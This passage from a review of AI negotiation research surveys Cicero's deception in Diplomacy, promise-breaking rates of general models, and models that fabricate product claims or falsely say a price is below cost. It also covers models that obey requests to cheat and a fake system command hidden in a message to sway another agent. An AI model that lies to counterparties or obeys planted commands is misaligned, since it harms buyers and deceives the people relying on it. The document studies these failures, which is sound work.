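By this measure, Cicero broke its word to people about half as often as they broke theirs to each other, but the measure is rough. When the researchers checked it by hand, only 51 percent of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it missed 29 percent of the real ones. It also covers only commitments to specific moves, so it may not count a player who agrees to a lasting alliance and then attacks.

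Cicero persuaded people about half as often as other people did. This may be partly because players distrusted the program. They could usually tell which opponents were copies of Cicero, and their guesses improved as the game went on.

The players also labelled every message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and every message they received as true or a lie. They marked 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of those from people, even though Cicero apparently broke fewer commitments. People told each other 45 deliberate lies, and the recipients caught five.

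Players admitted to lying more often to Cicero than to each other, perhaps because they believed the program held no grudges. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that the 273 admitted lies to Cicero made up 3.7 percent of all the messages people sent, while lies to other people made up 0.6 percent. But people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other. As a share of the messages sent to each kind of player, the rates were about 5 percent for Cicero and 2 percent for people.

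### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it talks to. Cicero bases each message on the orders it plans to play, which they say maximises its honesty. Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, said publicly that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" an ally.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, went through the published games and called Cicero an expert liar. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then told England it would help defend the North Sea if anyone invaded, and once England believed this, it told Germany they could attack. In the same game it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement,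 and said it had expected Russia to attack first.

Cicero also made a false claim unrelated to strategy. After it had been offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

#### How a true message becomes a broken promise

Cicero can make a promise it plans to keep and later break it. It recomputes its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and it plays the most recent plan at the end of the turn. In the earlier example, it truthfully told Italy that Serbia would support the move to Bulgaria. If Turkey then writes something that makes an attack on Serbia look likely, Cicero may decide that Serbia should hold its position instead. Nothing in the design requires Cicero to warn Italy, and the filter against revealing too much may even block a warning. Italy then attacks Bulgaria without support and fails.

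Cicero's earlier words do have some influence on its final move, but not much. It chooses the orders a that maximise

u(a) + λ log τ(a),

where u(a) is its expected score, τ(a) is the probability that a person who had held the same conversations would play a, and λ is only 0.003. Suppose a person in Cicero's position would be 100 times as likely to keep the promise as to break it. The formula then favours keeping it by 0.003 × log 100, or about 0.014. Cicero would break the promise for any gain in expected score above 1.4 percentage points, when the average player's score is about 14 percent.

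Cicero's planner does not consider how a betrayal affects a relationship. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero reasons about messages only in terms of moves in the current turn. A person might keep a promise that weakens her position now because she will need her ally in three turns, but Cicero cannot reason this way about its own messages.

Cicero's plan also doesn't look as far ahead as players' conversations do. The planner chooses orders for the current turn only, and a model that imitates people fills in the next few moves. When Cicero agrees to leave a border empty for years, it is therefore writing what people tend to write in that situation, and the agreement is never part of its plan.

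#### What the examples establish

Park and colleagues point out that a change of plans cannot explain the North Sea case, because Cicero made its offer to England after it had planned the attack with Germany. A more likely explanation is that the offer was conditional. An intent is a list of orders and can't represent "I will defend you if someone invades", so the planner had little control over the offer. The check for contradictions also caught only 65 percent of conflicting messages in a test. The deception could therefore occur even though the system was designed to avoid it.

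Cicero's claim about a girlfriend looks like simple imitation of its training messages, which were full of remarks about players' lives. The designers had blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone", to keep Cicero from inventing similar remarks, but this one got through. Park and colleagues note that it may still have helped Cicero by making it seem human.

Much of the disagreement is about what honesty requires. Park and colleagues count a system as deceptive if it regularly produces false beliefs in others while pursuing some goal other than the truth, whether or not it has intentions. Bakhtin and colleagues tied each of Cicero's messages to its current plan, a weaker standard. Cicero mostly met that standard, and its games with people suggest that it broke specific promises less often than they did. But the phrase "never intentionally backstab" gave the public the wrong idea.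 An ally wants to know whether support will arrive, and she can't learn that from an accurate report of a plan that may change a minute later.

Park and colleagues' examples show that serious deception happened, but not how often. Park and colleagues also overstate Meta's precaution when they say that it trained Cicero on a truthful subset of the data. Meta used that subset to train the model that labelled messages with intents, while the model that wrote Cicero's messages learned from both honest and dishonest players.

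A negotiating agent that replans as it talks has the same weakness. If it tells a supplier that it will order 500 units, then finds a cheaper source and switches, the supplier loses out even though the statement was accurate when made. A designer could store each promise and make the planner either keep it or send a correction before acting. Other options are to raise the penalty for breaking a promise far above the few thousandths that Cicero used, or to let players make binding agreements, as DeepMind's researchers did with other Diplomacy agents. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's value model to protect people receiving proposals by flagging those that are likely to be deceptive.

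### General models at the same board

Cicero needed millions of Diplomacy messages and a planner built for this one game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets general models play without special training. The software describes the board in text, lists every legal move and keeps a private diary for each player. Even models with 24 billion parameters could complete a game.

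In the main test, each model played France 20 times against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Games ended by 1925 at the latest, with three rounds of messages per turn. A model earns one point for each year it survives after 1900 and one for each centre it holds at the end, plus a bonus for winning early. Surviving to 1925 with ten centres earns 35 points. In an earlier version of the paper, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) list scores for 12 models, from 41.2 for OpenAI's o3 and 40.6 for Kimi-K2 down to 29.4 for the small Gemma-3-12B.

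These scores depend heavily on the instructions the models receive. Mistral-Small at first ordered its units to hold 59 percent of the time, which wastes turns. Instructions that demanded attacks cut this to 24 percent. Devstral-Small, playing France, won three of ten games with the basic instructions and nine of ten with the most aggressive ones.

#### Talking can make play worse

Duffy and colleagues noticed that o3 stayed on good terms with the other players even as it grew, and wondered whether this was holding it back, so they repeated the test for o3 and Kimi-K2 without messages. o3 led Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points with messages, a gap that could easily be chance, and by 3.1 points without them. Friendly relations may have made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory.

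*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with older models. In games with four agents, OpenAI's o1 finished with 17 centres when the agents couldn't talk and 10 when they could. Its predecessor, o1-preview, fell from 15 to 11. But GPT-4o rose from 15 to 17, and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 0 to 5.

Yao and colleagues suggest that intense social interaction disrupts o1's planning, but o1 may instead, like o3, have made friends and then avoided attacking their centres. In their figures, a larger share of o1's moves and attacks succeeded when it could exchange messages, which would be surprising if its planning were confused. It also had the highest rate of accepted proposals, about 67 percent, and its messages were far more peaceful than those of any other model. Each figure appears to come from a single game, so none of these changes is certain.

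#### Promises

Duffy and colleagues also measured how often four models kept their promises, over eight games each. GPT-4o read each model's messages, picked out the clearest promise and sorted it into one of four types. A second copy of GPT-4o then checked that promise against the next set of orders. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2 percent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2 percent, with the other two in between. The table gives the percentage broken for each type.

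| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 10.4 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 | 34.1 | 25.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7 | 23.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

The kinds of promises Kimi-K2 made explain little of its poor record of keeping them. Nearly half were promises to join an attack, which every model often broke, but Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48 percent of its promises if it had made the same mix as Gemini.

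These figures aren't comparable with Cicero's 0.8 percent, so they don't show that general models are far less honest. Wongkamjan and colleagues divided broken commitments by all messages, most of which promise nothing, while Duffy and colleagues divided them by promises.

Duffy and colleagues interpret the pattern in the table as strategic, with models keeping the promises that restrict them least. Incompetence may explain part of it. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and some of these models often did nothing. Supporting an ally requires exactly the right order in the right turn, and the game rejected 6 to 14 percent of the models' orders as invalid. The judging is also uncertain. Three judges agreed only moderately in a check on 50 messages, and all three were GPT-4o with different settings, so even perfect agreement wouldn't have shown that they were right.

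The reason promised support fails to arrive matters a good deal to a developer, because better software could fix invalid orders but would not stop a model from breaking its word whenever it gains by doing so. The reason may not matter much to an ally, who goes without the support either way.

In a separate test, the researchers made every other power an enemy of Turkey and told the model playing Turkey to win them over using a particular method. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake system command hidden in a message also worked well and produced the largest changes in attitude. The target was always Mistral-Small, so a stronger model might be harder to fool.

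In a launch post on Every, one of the project's builders describes o3 as scheming and manipulative and Claude as often choosing peace over victory. These are impressions from watching games, and the description of o3 contrasts sharply with the benchmark, where it was well liked. Both could be accurate, since a successful manipulator would probably be on good terms with its victims.

### How people and models write

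If models persuade people less often than other people do, how they write might be the reason. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to label the messages in about 4,000 games between people for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport and apologising. They first compared the model's labels with expert labels on 128 messages.

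All eight tactics correlated positively with gaining centres in the same year, but only weakly. The strongest correlations were 0.24 for discussing specific moves and 0.20 for rapport. A program given only a player's tactics could predict whether they would gain centres 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The tactics may not have caused the gains, because players who write more also use more of every tactic, and a player in a strong position may have more people to write to.

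The researchers then had three open models write a single reply in each of 1,000 situations from real games. They represented each writer's style as eight numbers, each giving how often one tactic appeared per sentence, and measured how far the models' styles were from people's. Magistral, the largest of the three, was closest. A version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 was furthest away, especially in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people did.

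Further training on 18,420 messages from players who were gaining centres brought all three models closer to human style. Li and colleagues did not have the retrained models play, so it is unknown whether the training made them better negotiators. The earlier results suggest caution, since a model that learns to be warmer may also become slower to attack.

Newer models don't necessarily trust each other more. In *Age of LLM* (2026), 15 models, including GPT-5.5, played 54 matches of a different war game for two players. They sent many diplomatic messages but accepted peace only once. They had little reason to accept it more often, because peace meant a draw, the instructions emphasized victory, and a ceasefire left the other side free to launch a nuclear weapon. The game also had no third player to ally against, whereas in Diplomacy a common enemy is often the best reason to believe a promise.

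## Lying and bluffing in bargaining

Players of the board game Diplomacy expect lies, and the rules allow them. Someone buying a used car expects the seller to haggle, but to answer truthfully when asked whether the car has been in a collision. Law and custom similarly tolerate some deception in bargaining and punish the rest, so a principal has reason to care which kind her agent uses.

### Five ways to mislead a buyer

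In Li and Shi's example, a seller asks $15,000 for her 2019 Honda Civic but would take $12,000. Suppose also that the car has been in a collision and its gearbox has begun to slip. Her agent could mislead a buyer in five ways.

| Kind of deception | In the car sale | Under the rule for US lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| False statement of fact | The agent writes that the car has never had a collision. | Forbidden |
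| Bluff about a limit | It writes that the owner won't take less than $14,000. | Ordinarily allowed |
| Silence | It never mentions the gearbox. | Usually allowed |
| Misleading truth | It writes that a mechanic found no faults last week, but he checked only the brakes. | Can count as a false statement |
| Broken promise | It agrees to hold the car until Saturday and sells it to someone else on Friday. | Not covered in itself |

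The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 governs lawyers' truthfulness toward others, and states adopt it with small changes. Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-504.1. Truthfulness in statements to others* forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. A lawyer must also disclose a material fact if silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality prevents it. Otherwise, lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer facts to the other side. The association's comment on the rule adds that a partly true but misleading statement can amount to a false one.

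A comment to the legal ethics rule on truthfulness allows lawyers to bluff about a client's limit. By convention, negotiators don't treat an estimate of price or value, or a claim about what a party would settle for, as a statement of material fact. Under State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, this exemption doesn't cover specific claims that someone could verify, such as a false cost figure. The Law for Lawyers Today's *must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) gives the example of a lawyer who misstates a cost that she knows is only $20 per employee. An agent selling a car could bluff that the owner won't go below $14,000, but couldn't claim that the owner paid $14,000 for it if she paid $11,000.

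Language models readily go from bluffing to lying. In one negotiation from *Who Should Know What?*, a Claude Sonnet seller with a cost of 22.4 rejected an offer of 25, claiming it was below cost. In its private reasoning, the seller had noted that 25 would bring a profit of 2.6 and that it should push for more. It then rejected 26 for the same stated reason, although that price would have given it 3.6 of the 4.2 available. A lawyer who wrote that 26 was below cost would have misstated a fact, whereas "I won't sell for 26" would have been an ordinary bluff.

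Rule 4.1 applies to lawyers, not to software or a person selling a Civic. Ordinary sellers are subject to fraud law and, if they are businesses, to consumer law such as Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive practices. Breaking a promise is mostly a contract matter. But if the agent promises to wait until Saturday when it already plans to sell on Friday, it misstates its present plan, and American courts can treat such a promise as fraud.

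The usual moral defence of bluffing is that everyone knows it happens, as Albert Carr argued in a 1968 article comparing business to poker. An experienced buyer discounts the claim that the owner won't take less than $14,000, so it hardly deceives him. The defence is much weaker when the listener is a first-time buyer, who may not know the convention.

### Where the deception comes from

Sometimes the instructions push an agent towards deception. In Li and Shi's car sale, the agent is instructed not to reveal the owner's minimum, or even that she has one. If the buyer asks for her lowest price, the agent fails the test by replying that it can neither confirm nor deny a minimum. It can pass honestly by making a counter-offer above $12,000 and leaving the question unanswered. But if the buyer persists, it could easily end up claiming that no minimum exists. A principal who wants to avoid this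 could let her agent say that her limit is private.

Telling a model to be honest is not enough to stop it from making false claims. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote product listings in competition with other sellers. Each model saw some of the product's true features and its rivals' listings, and could add claims of its own. An added claim did not count as a fabrication if it described a true feature that the model hadn't seen. Even when told to be honest, the models had fabrication rates of 63 to 80 percent under competitive pressure.

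#### Imitating people

Language models learned to haggle from text written by people, who bluff when they haggle. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain against copies of themselves over groceries such as rice and bananas. For up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously sent each other a price and a message. Once the buyer's price met or exceeded the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

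In some negotiations, only one side knew the other's limit. GPT-5.2 rated how honestly the informed side spoke about its own limit, on a scale where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant being helpful even against one's own interest. Every model averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller called $1.95 a fair price, about 51 percent above its $1.29 limit.

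The judge also rated how much the uninformed side trusted what it heard, on a scale where 2 meant weighing claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them. Averages ran from 2.3 to 2.7. This undermines Carr's defence of bluffing by analogy with poker, because poker players expect bluffs and don't take them at face value. When neither side knew the other's limit, most averages fell below 2.

Imitation is probably not the whole explanation, since developers also train these models with rewards. The cause is also uncertain in an early case from 2017. A network that Lewis and colleagues trained to divide books, hats and balls sometimes showed interest in an item worth nothing to it, then gave the item up as if making a concession. The researchers noted that nobody had designed this and attributed it to the network's pursuit of points, but the people whose conversations it had learned from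 may have used the same trick.

#### Training to win

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the effect of reward more directly. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real electronics from Amazon. For each product, 20 simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini, compared two pitches. One training method taught the model to write more like the pitch that most customers preferred. A second method, text feedback, also taught it to predict the customers' comments. They did the same with campaign statements based on real candidates' biographies.

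GPT-4o then checked the results against the original descriptions. The extra share in the table is how far above 50 percent the trained model scored against its untrained version.

| Model and training | Extra share of sales (points) | Misleading pitches, before and after (%) | Extra share of votes (points) | Campaign disinformation, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred texts | 0.08 | 0.91 → 1.43 | 2.41 | 5.70 → 6.97 |
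| Qwen, text feedback | 0.52 | 0.91 → 1.27 | 3.04 | 5.70 → 7.23 |
| Llama, preferred texts | 6.26 | 2.28 → 2.41 | 4.16 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Llama, text feedback | 5.93 | 2.28 → 2.60 | 4.87 | 5.08 → 6.41 |

Deception rose in every row of the table, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. After training with text feedback, for example, one pitch described a watch case as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent rise in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Llama's sales gain of 6.26 points came with an increase in the share of misleading pitches from 2.28 to 2.41 percent, a relative rise of about 6 percent.

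The table gives little reason to think that lies produced the extra sales. With text feedback, Llama's sales rose 5.93 points, while misleading pitches became only 0.32 points more common. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain sale, those pitches would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. Qwen's sales barely rose, although its misleading pitches increased by the largest proportion. Real people preferred the trained Llama's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the false claims, most of that preference must have come from better writing or emphasis.

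Miceli-Barone and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B to bargain for the largest share of the surplus. Training the buyer moved prices in its favour by about 45 percent of the surplus and lowered its honesty rating by 0.35 points. Trained sellers gained about as much, and their honesty ratings fell by up to 0.72 points. One trained seller got an average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by trading. But in joint training, the trained model's messages stayed bland while its offers became much more demanding. If the same is true of the other trained versions, tougher offers produced most of the gains, and the lower honesty ratings may partly reflect how the judge viewed those offers.

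### Asking a machine to cheat

A principal may also want her agent to deceive. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a standard test of cheating. People saw ten die rolls and earned from one cent for each reported 1 to six cents for each reported 6. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program report them.

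About 95 percent of the people who reported for themselves were honest. About 75 percent were honest when they had to write explicit rules for the program, such as "if the roll is 3, report 6", and about 50 percent were when they chose example data to train it on. When people only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent chose full accuracy. Köbis and colleagues think that a vague goal lets people profit from cheating without asking for it.

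In a further experiment, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for an agent that was either a person or a language model. About a quarter requested some cheating, with no clear difference between those instructing a person and those instructing a model. The models complied more often than the people did. When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 98 percent of cases and Llama 3.3 in 79 percent. In a second task, where agents could under-report income taxed for the Red Cross, the models complied in about 60 percent of cases. Across the two tasks, people acting as agents complied with about 25 to 40 percent of such requests, although they earned more by complying.

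Only part of this applies to negotiation. "Get the best price" resembles the profit end of the dial, since it sets a goal and leaves the method to the agent. But most principals give a negotiating agent written instructions, so the rate of about a quarter is probably a better guide than the results from the dial. A die roll also has one true answer and no opponent, whereas a car buyer expects some bluffing and can check the vehicle's history. Köbis and colleagues note that their tasks had no social component.

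The finding about compliance matters more for negotiation. A human broker might refuse to deny the collision, which would protect the buyer. An agent that does whatever its principal asks removes this protection, although newer models may refuse more often than those in the study. The most effective safeguard was a specific ban, at the end of the user's message, on misreporting a die roll under any circumstances. General reminders about fairness and integrity worked less well. A ban on false statements about the Civic's history, condition and cost would therefore probably work better than an instruction to be ethical.

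### Agents persuading other agents

An agent can steer another into a poor purchase without saying anything false. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a December post by the software company Salesforce, describes a buyer who asks for a reliable sedan and whose assistant then recommends a Tesla Model 3. In 450 test scenarios with six models that can read images, a seller's agent tried to talk a buyer's agent out of its preferred product. Adding product photos or community-style posts made the sales pitch about 17 percent more persuasive than text alone, but LinkedIn-style posts made models more sceptical.

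In one set of tests with misinformation, models became more cautious when they read a description of a misleading image, but easier to sway when they saw the image itself. This also held for larger, more capable models. A buyer's agent that resists false claims in text may therefore fall for a photograph doctored to hide a car's damage.

The post also warns that one persuasive agent can sway a whole network of others, and applies this to procurement. The warning is based on *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), which studied opinions on public policy, not purchases. The paper ran 4,400 simulations in which agents read and posted messages for ten rounds, and measured each agent's opinion after every round. With one persuader, about half of the GPT-4o agents moved to its side. Some repeated its arguments to others, although nobody had told them to persuade anyone.

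When Venkit and colleagues added a second persuader with the opposite view, many agents swung back and forth, but average opinions ended much closer to those the models gave without any persuasion. This is more reassuring than the paper's statement that the second persuader produced polarization instead of balance. If the result holds for shopping, a buyer's agent would benefit from hearing from competing dealers before it reports back.

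Seller agents can also commit fraud in markets where they know more than the buyer. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates services like car repair, where an expert both diagnoses the problem and sells the solution. Seller agents tried to defraud customers when they could, whether they had default instructions or were told to be selfish. Instructions to care about fairness or the total benefit nearly eliminated these attempts. Buyer agents made fraud easier by entering the market whenever prices were low, without considering what the seller would gain by cheating.

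### Detecting a deceptive offer

*Should I Trust You?* tests a detector that makes exactly this comparison between what an offer promises and what the proposer could gain by breaking it. Suppose that player j promises to do x_j and asks player i to do x_i. Without the proposal, i would do y_i, and if j betrays i, j will do y_j instead of x_j. Write u_i and u_j for what each player can expect from a pair of actions. The detector calculates three numbers:

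- bait = u_i(x_i, x_j) − u_i(y_i, x_j), which is how attractive the offer looks if j keeps the promise;
- switch = u_i(x_i, x_j) − u_i(x_i, y_j), which is how much i loses if j breaks it;
- edge = u_j(x_i, y_j) − u_j(y_i, y_j), which is how much j gains by having i comply before the betrayal.

The Civic's seller might ask for a $500 deposit and promise to hold the car until Saturday. If she keeps her word, the buyer gains $1,000, compared with $600 from buying another car today, so the bait is $400. If she keeps the deposit and sells the car to someone else, he loses $500, so the switch is $1,500. Her edge is the $500 deposit. All three numbers would be the same if she were honest, because a deposit always gives the seller something to gain by cheating. The detector therefore also uses the wording of the message.

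The researchers tested the lie detector in Diplomacy, where Cicero's planner can estimate how good each outcome would be for each player. They used 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, from games in which people had marked their own lies. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are lies, and recall is the share of lies that the detector flags.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual detector | 0.950 | 0.238 |
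| Language-model judge | 0.095 | 0.551 |

The detector flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. The one false alarm was a message in which Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word. The judge caught about 44 lies but also flagged 412 true messages, for a precision of about 0.10. Flagging messages at random would have given 0.08, since 8 percent of them were lies. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and a current model would probably do better. On a larger set of games that included Cicero, the detector's precision fell from 0.95 to 0.727.

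Two thirds of the lies the detector missed contained no explicit proposal for it to evaluate. In a car sale, it could flag a promise to hold the car for the buyer, but not a claim that the car had never been in a collision. It would also need an estimate of what the seller stands to gain, which a buyer can usually only guess from market prices. For a claim about the car's past, checking the vehicle's records would be more useful than analysing the message.

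### What honesty costs

An agent can refuse to lie without revealing everything. In Liu's tests, the agents that lost surplus by revealing their limit could have avoided the loss by not mentioning it, so their results are little evidence of how much surplus an agent loses by being truthful.

Lying went with only a small advantage in PieArena, which suggests that negotiators lose little by being truthful. One negotiator typically told about 0.6 more lies per message than the other, which by Zhu and colleagues' estimate corresponds to 1.9 percentage points of the surplus. If the Civic's buyer would pay up to $14,000, the surplus is $2,000, and the advantage to the negotiator who lies more would be about $38. Even that may overstate the benefit of lying, since tough negotiators may both lie more and demand more.

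In the grocery experiment, deception had no obvious benefit. When only the seller knew both limits, buyers took 58 to 70 percent of the surplus, and when only the buyer knew, sellers took 62 to 68 percent. The informed side misled its opponent and still did worse, apparently because it conceded towards the uninformed side's ambitious prices. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also show that less honest models earned no more than others, but this comparison can't show whether lying helps, because each model bargained with its own copy and whatever one copy gained by lying, the other lost. A better test would run the same agent against the same opponents, with and without a ban on false statements.

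Whether lying pays also depends on the market's rules. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, a platform can't check product claims, but it does see complaints. It lowers a seller's reputation r, a number from 0 to 1, by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate, c sets the severity, and τ is a tolerance for mistaken complaints. With their value of 0.075 for τ, an honest seller with a complaint rate of 7 percent loses nothing, while one with a rate of 12 percent is penalised. The factor λ makes the penalty larger for trusted sellers, whose buyers scrutinise claims less and so complain less often. The models fabricated much less once it cost them sales, provided that they also received a note after each fall in reputation telling them to reconsider what they had done.

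A deposit can make lying less profitable. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, let GPT-4o sellers back a quality claim with money that they forfeited if a buyer successfully challenged it. Suppose that a good product sells for $10 and costs $6 to make, while a poor one costs $2. An honest seller of the good product earns $4, and a seller who passes off the poor one as good earns $8. Losing a $7 deposit would cut the dishonest seller's profit to $1. In the simulation, sellers exploited a ratings-only system and deceived buyers less when they risked losing a deposit.

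## When one side has the stronger model

In a real market, people will use whatever model they can afford, and many will face someone with a better one. In simulated sales of retail products, weaker models earned noticeably less as sellers and paid slightly more as buyers. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether the same happens with goods that people own.

### Project Deal

In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each got $100 to spend. For a week, their agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the office messaging system, without consulting anyone.

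The researchers ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only the deals in one of the all-Opus markets counted, and participants didn't learn which market it was until they had completed a survey. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants then exchanged the goods in person.

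In the mixed markets, people made about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Among items that sold in more than one market, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about a fifth of the $12 median price. A broken folding bike, with the same owner and buyer, went for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

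Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but this larger gap is between averages for different sets of goods. Even the same-item figures may be too high, because the agents chose their trading partners and Opus may have been better at finding keen buyers.

Participants hardly noticed the difference, although the survey showed them the results from all four markets. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred their Opus result. If the model made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. With so few people, the survey can't rule out a moderate preference for Opus.

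Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, which explained most of the difference. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid no less than other buyers. Instructions had a large effect in the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, but those entrants wrote and revised whole strategies. These employees only mentioned a preference in a short interview.

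Participants were randomly assigned a model, so the finding that Opus did better is fairly solid. But the size of its advantage may not carry over to other markets, because the participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes both models, and they traded mostly cheap things with colleagues using the company's money.

### A larger total or a larger share

A stronger model can help the side it represents by making the deal more valuable overall or by getting a larger share of the value. Project Deal is mainly evidence of the second effect. When an Opus agent gets a better price, the other person loses the same amount, and if both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the estimated price changes by only 23 cents.

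The two extra deals per person may be new value, or Opus agents may have reached the bargains first. The four markets produced 782 deals in total. The all-Opus market, the only one that counted, produced 186 and the other three averaged 199, so there is no sign that more Opus agents meant more trade.

The side with the weaker model can still gain when its opponent's model improves. Suppose a café buys beans from a roaster, both use weak agents, and the contract gives each of them a surplus of $500. The roaster then switches to a stronger agent, which finds that monthly instead of weekly deliveries would save the roaster $400 and cost the café only $100 in storage. This change would raise the total surplus from $1,000 to $1,300. If the roaster lowers its price by $150 in return, the café ends up with $550 and the roaster with $750. The café's share of the surplus falls from 50 to 42 percent,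 but it is $50 better off.

If the roaster lowers its price by only $50, the café ends up with $450 and would have been better off facing the old agent. The weaker side gains only if

p₁P₁ > p₀P₀,

where P is again the total surplus and p the weaker side's share, before (0) and after (1) the upgrade. With these totals, the café must keep at least 38.5 percent.

### Capability in a supply contract

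Liang and Xu measured both effects. In their negotiations, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They bargain over a quantity q and a total payment T. The buyer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. Their profits are

- buyer: 60 × E[min(D, q)] − T;
- seller: T − 30q.

D is demand, and E[min(D, q)] is the number of units the buyer can expect to sell. Adding the two profits cancels the payment T, which therefore only divides the total profit between the agents. The size of the total depends on the quantity q alone. The best quantity equals average demand, which gives a total of about $2,161 when demand is high and $961 when it is low.

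Liang and Xu first had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain with copies of themselves for up to ten rounds. They compared the models with an ideal negotiator from game theory, which draws the correct conclusion from every offer and expects the other side to do the same. The models almost always reached a deal and achieved 95.4 percent of the best possible total, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, while the ideal negotiator needs 1.25.

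To penalize delay, the researchers multiplied each side's profit by a discount factor once for every round after the first. A deal in round three keeps 81 percent of its value with a factor of 0.9, but only 16 percent with a factor of 0.4. With this discounting, the models' result falls to the 66.2 percent mentioned earlier, compared with 96.4 percent for the ideal negotiator.

| Models | Share of best total (%) | Rounds | Share after pricing delay (%) |
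|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest tier | 98.9 | 3.25 | 65.3 |
| Middle tier | 96.4 | 2.93 | 68.0 |
| Weakest tier | 91.0 | 2.75 | 65.4 |

The strongest models created more value but took longer, and their lead disappears when that value is discounted for delay. Liang and Xu describe the discounting as a stress test, since a round between two models takes seconds. The undiscounted figures are probably more useful unless a manager has to approve every offer.

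Liang and Xu conclude that a model's capability governs how much value a deal creates. The model's tier accounts for 66 percent of the variation in efficiency that their experimental factors explain. But those factors explain only 7 percent of all the variation among profitable deals, so a better model raises average efficiency but doesn't make individual deals predictable.

The researchers also paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. The table gives average profits in dollars.

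| Seller | Buyer | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 777 | 655 | 1,432 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 931 | 562 | 1,493 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 680 | 824 | 1,504 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 926 | 607 | 1,534 |

Upgrading only the seller raised the total by $61, but the buyer lost $93. Upgrading only the buyer raised the total by $72, but the seller lost $97. Unlike the café, the weaker side lost both times because the total grew by only about 5 percent. It had little room to grow, since two copies of GPT-5-mini already achieved 94 percent of the best total. A stronger opponent would be more likely to benefit both sides if the weaker models often missed good terms, as the weakest tier did, but the study didn't test such pairs.

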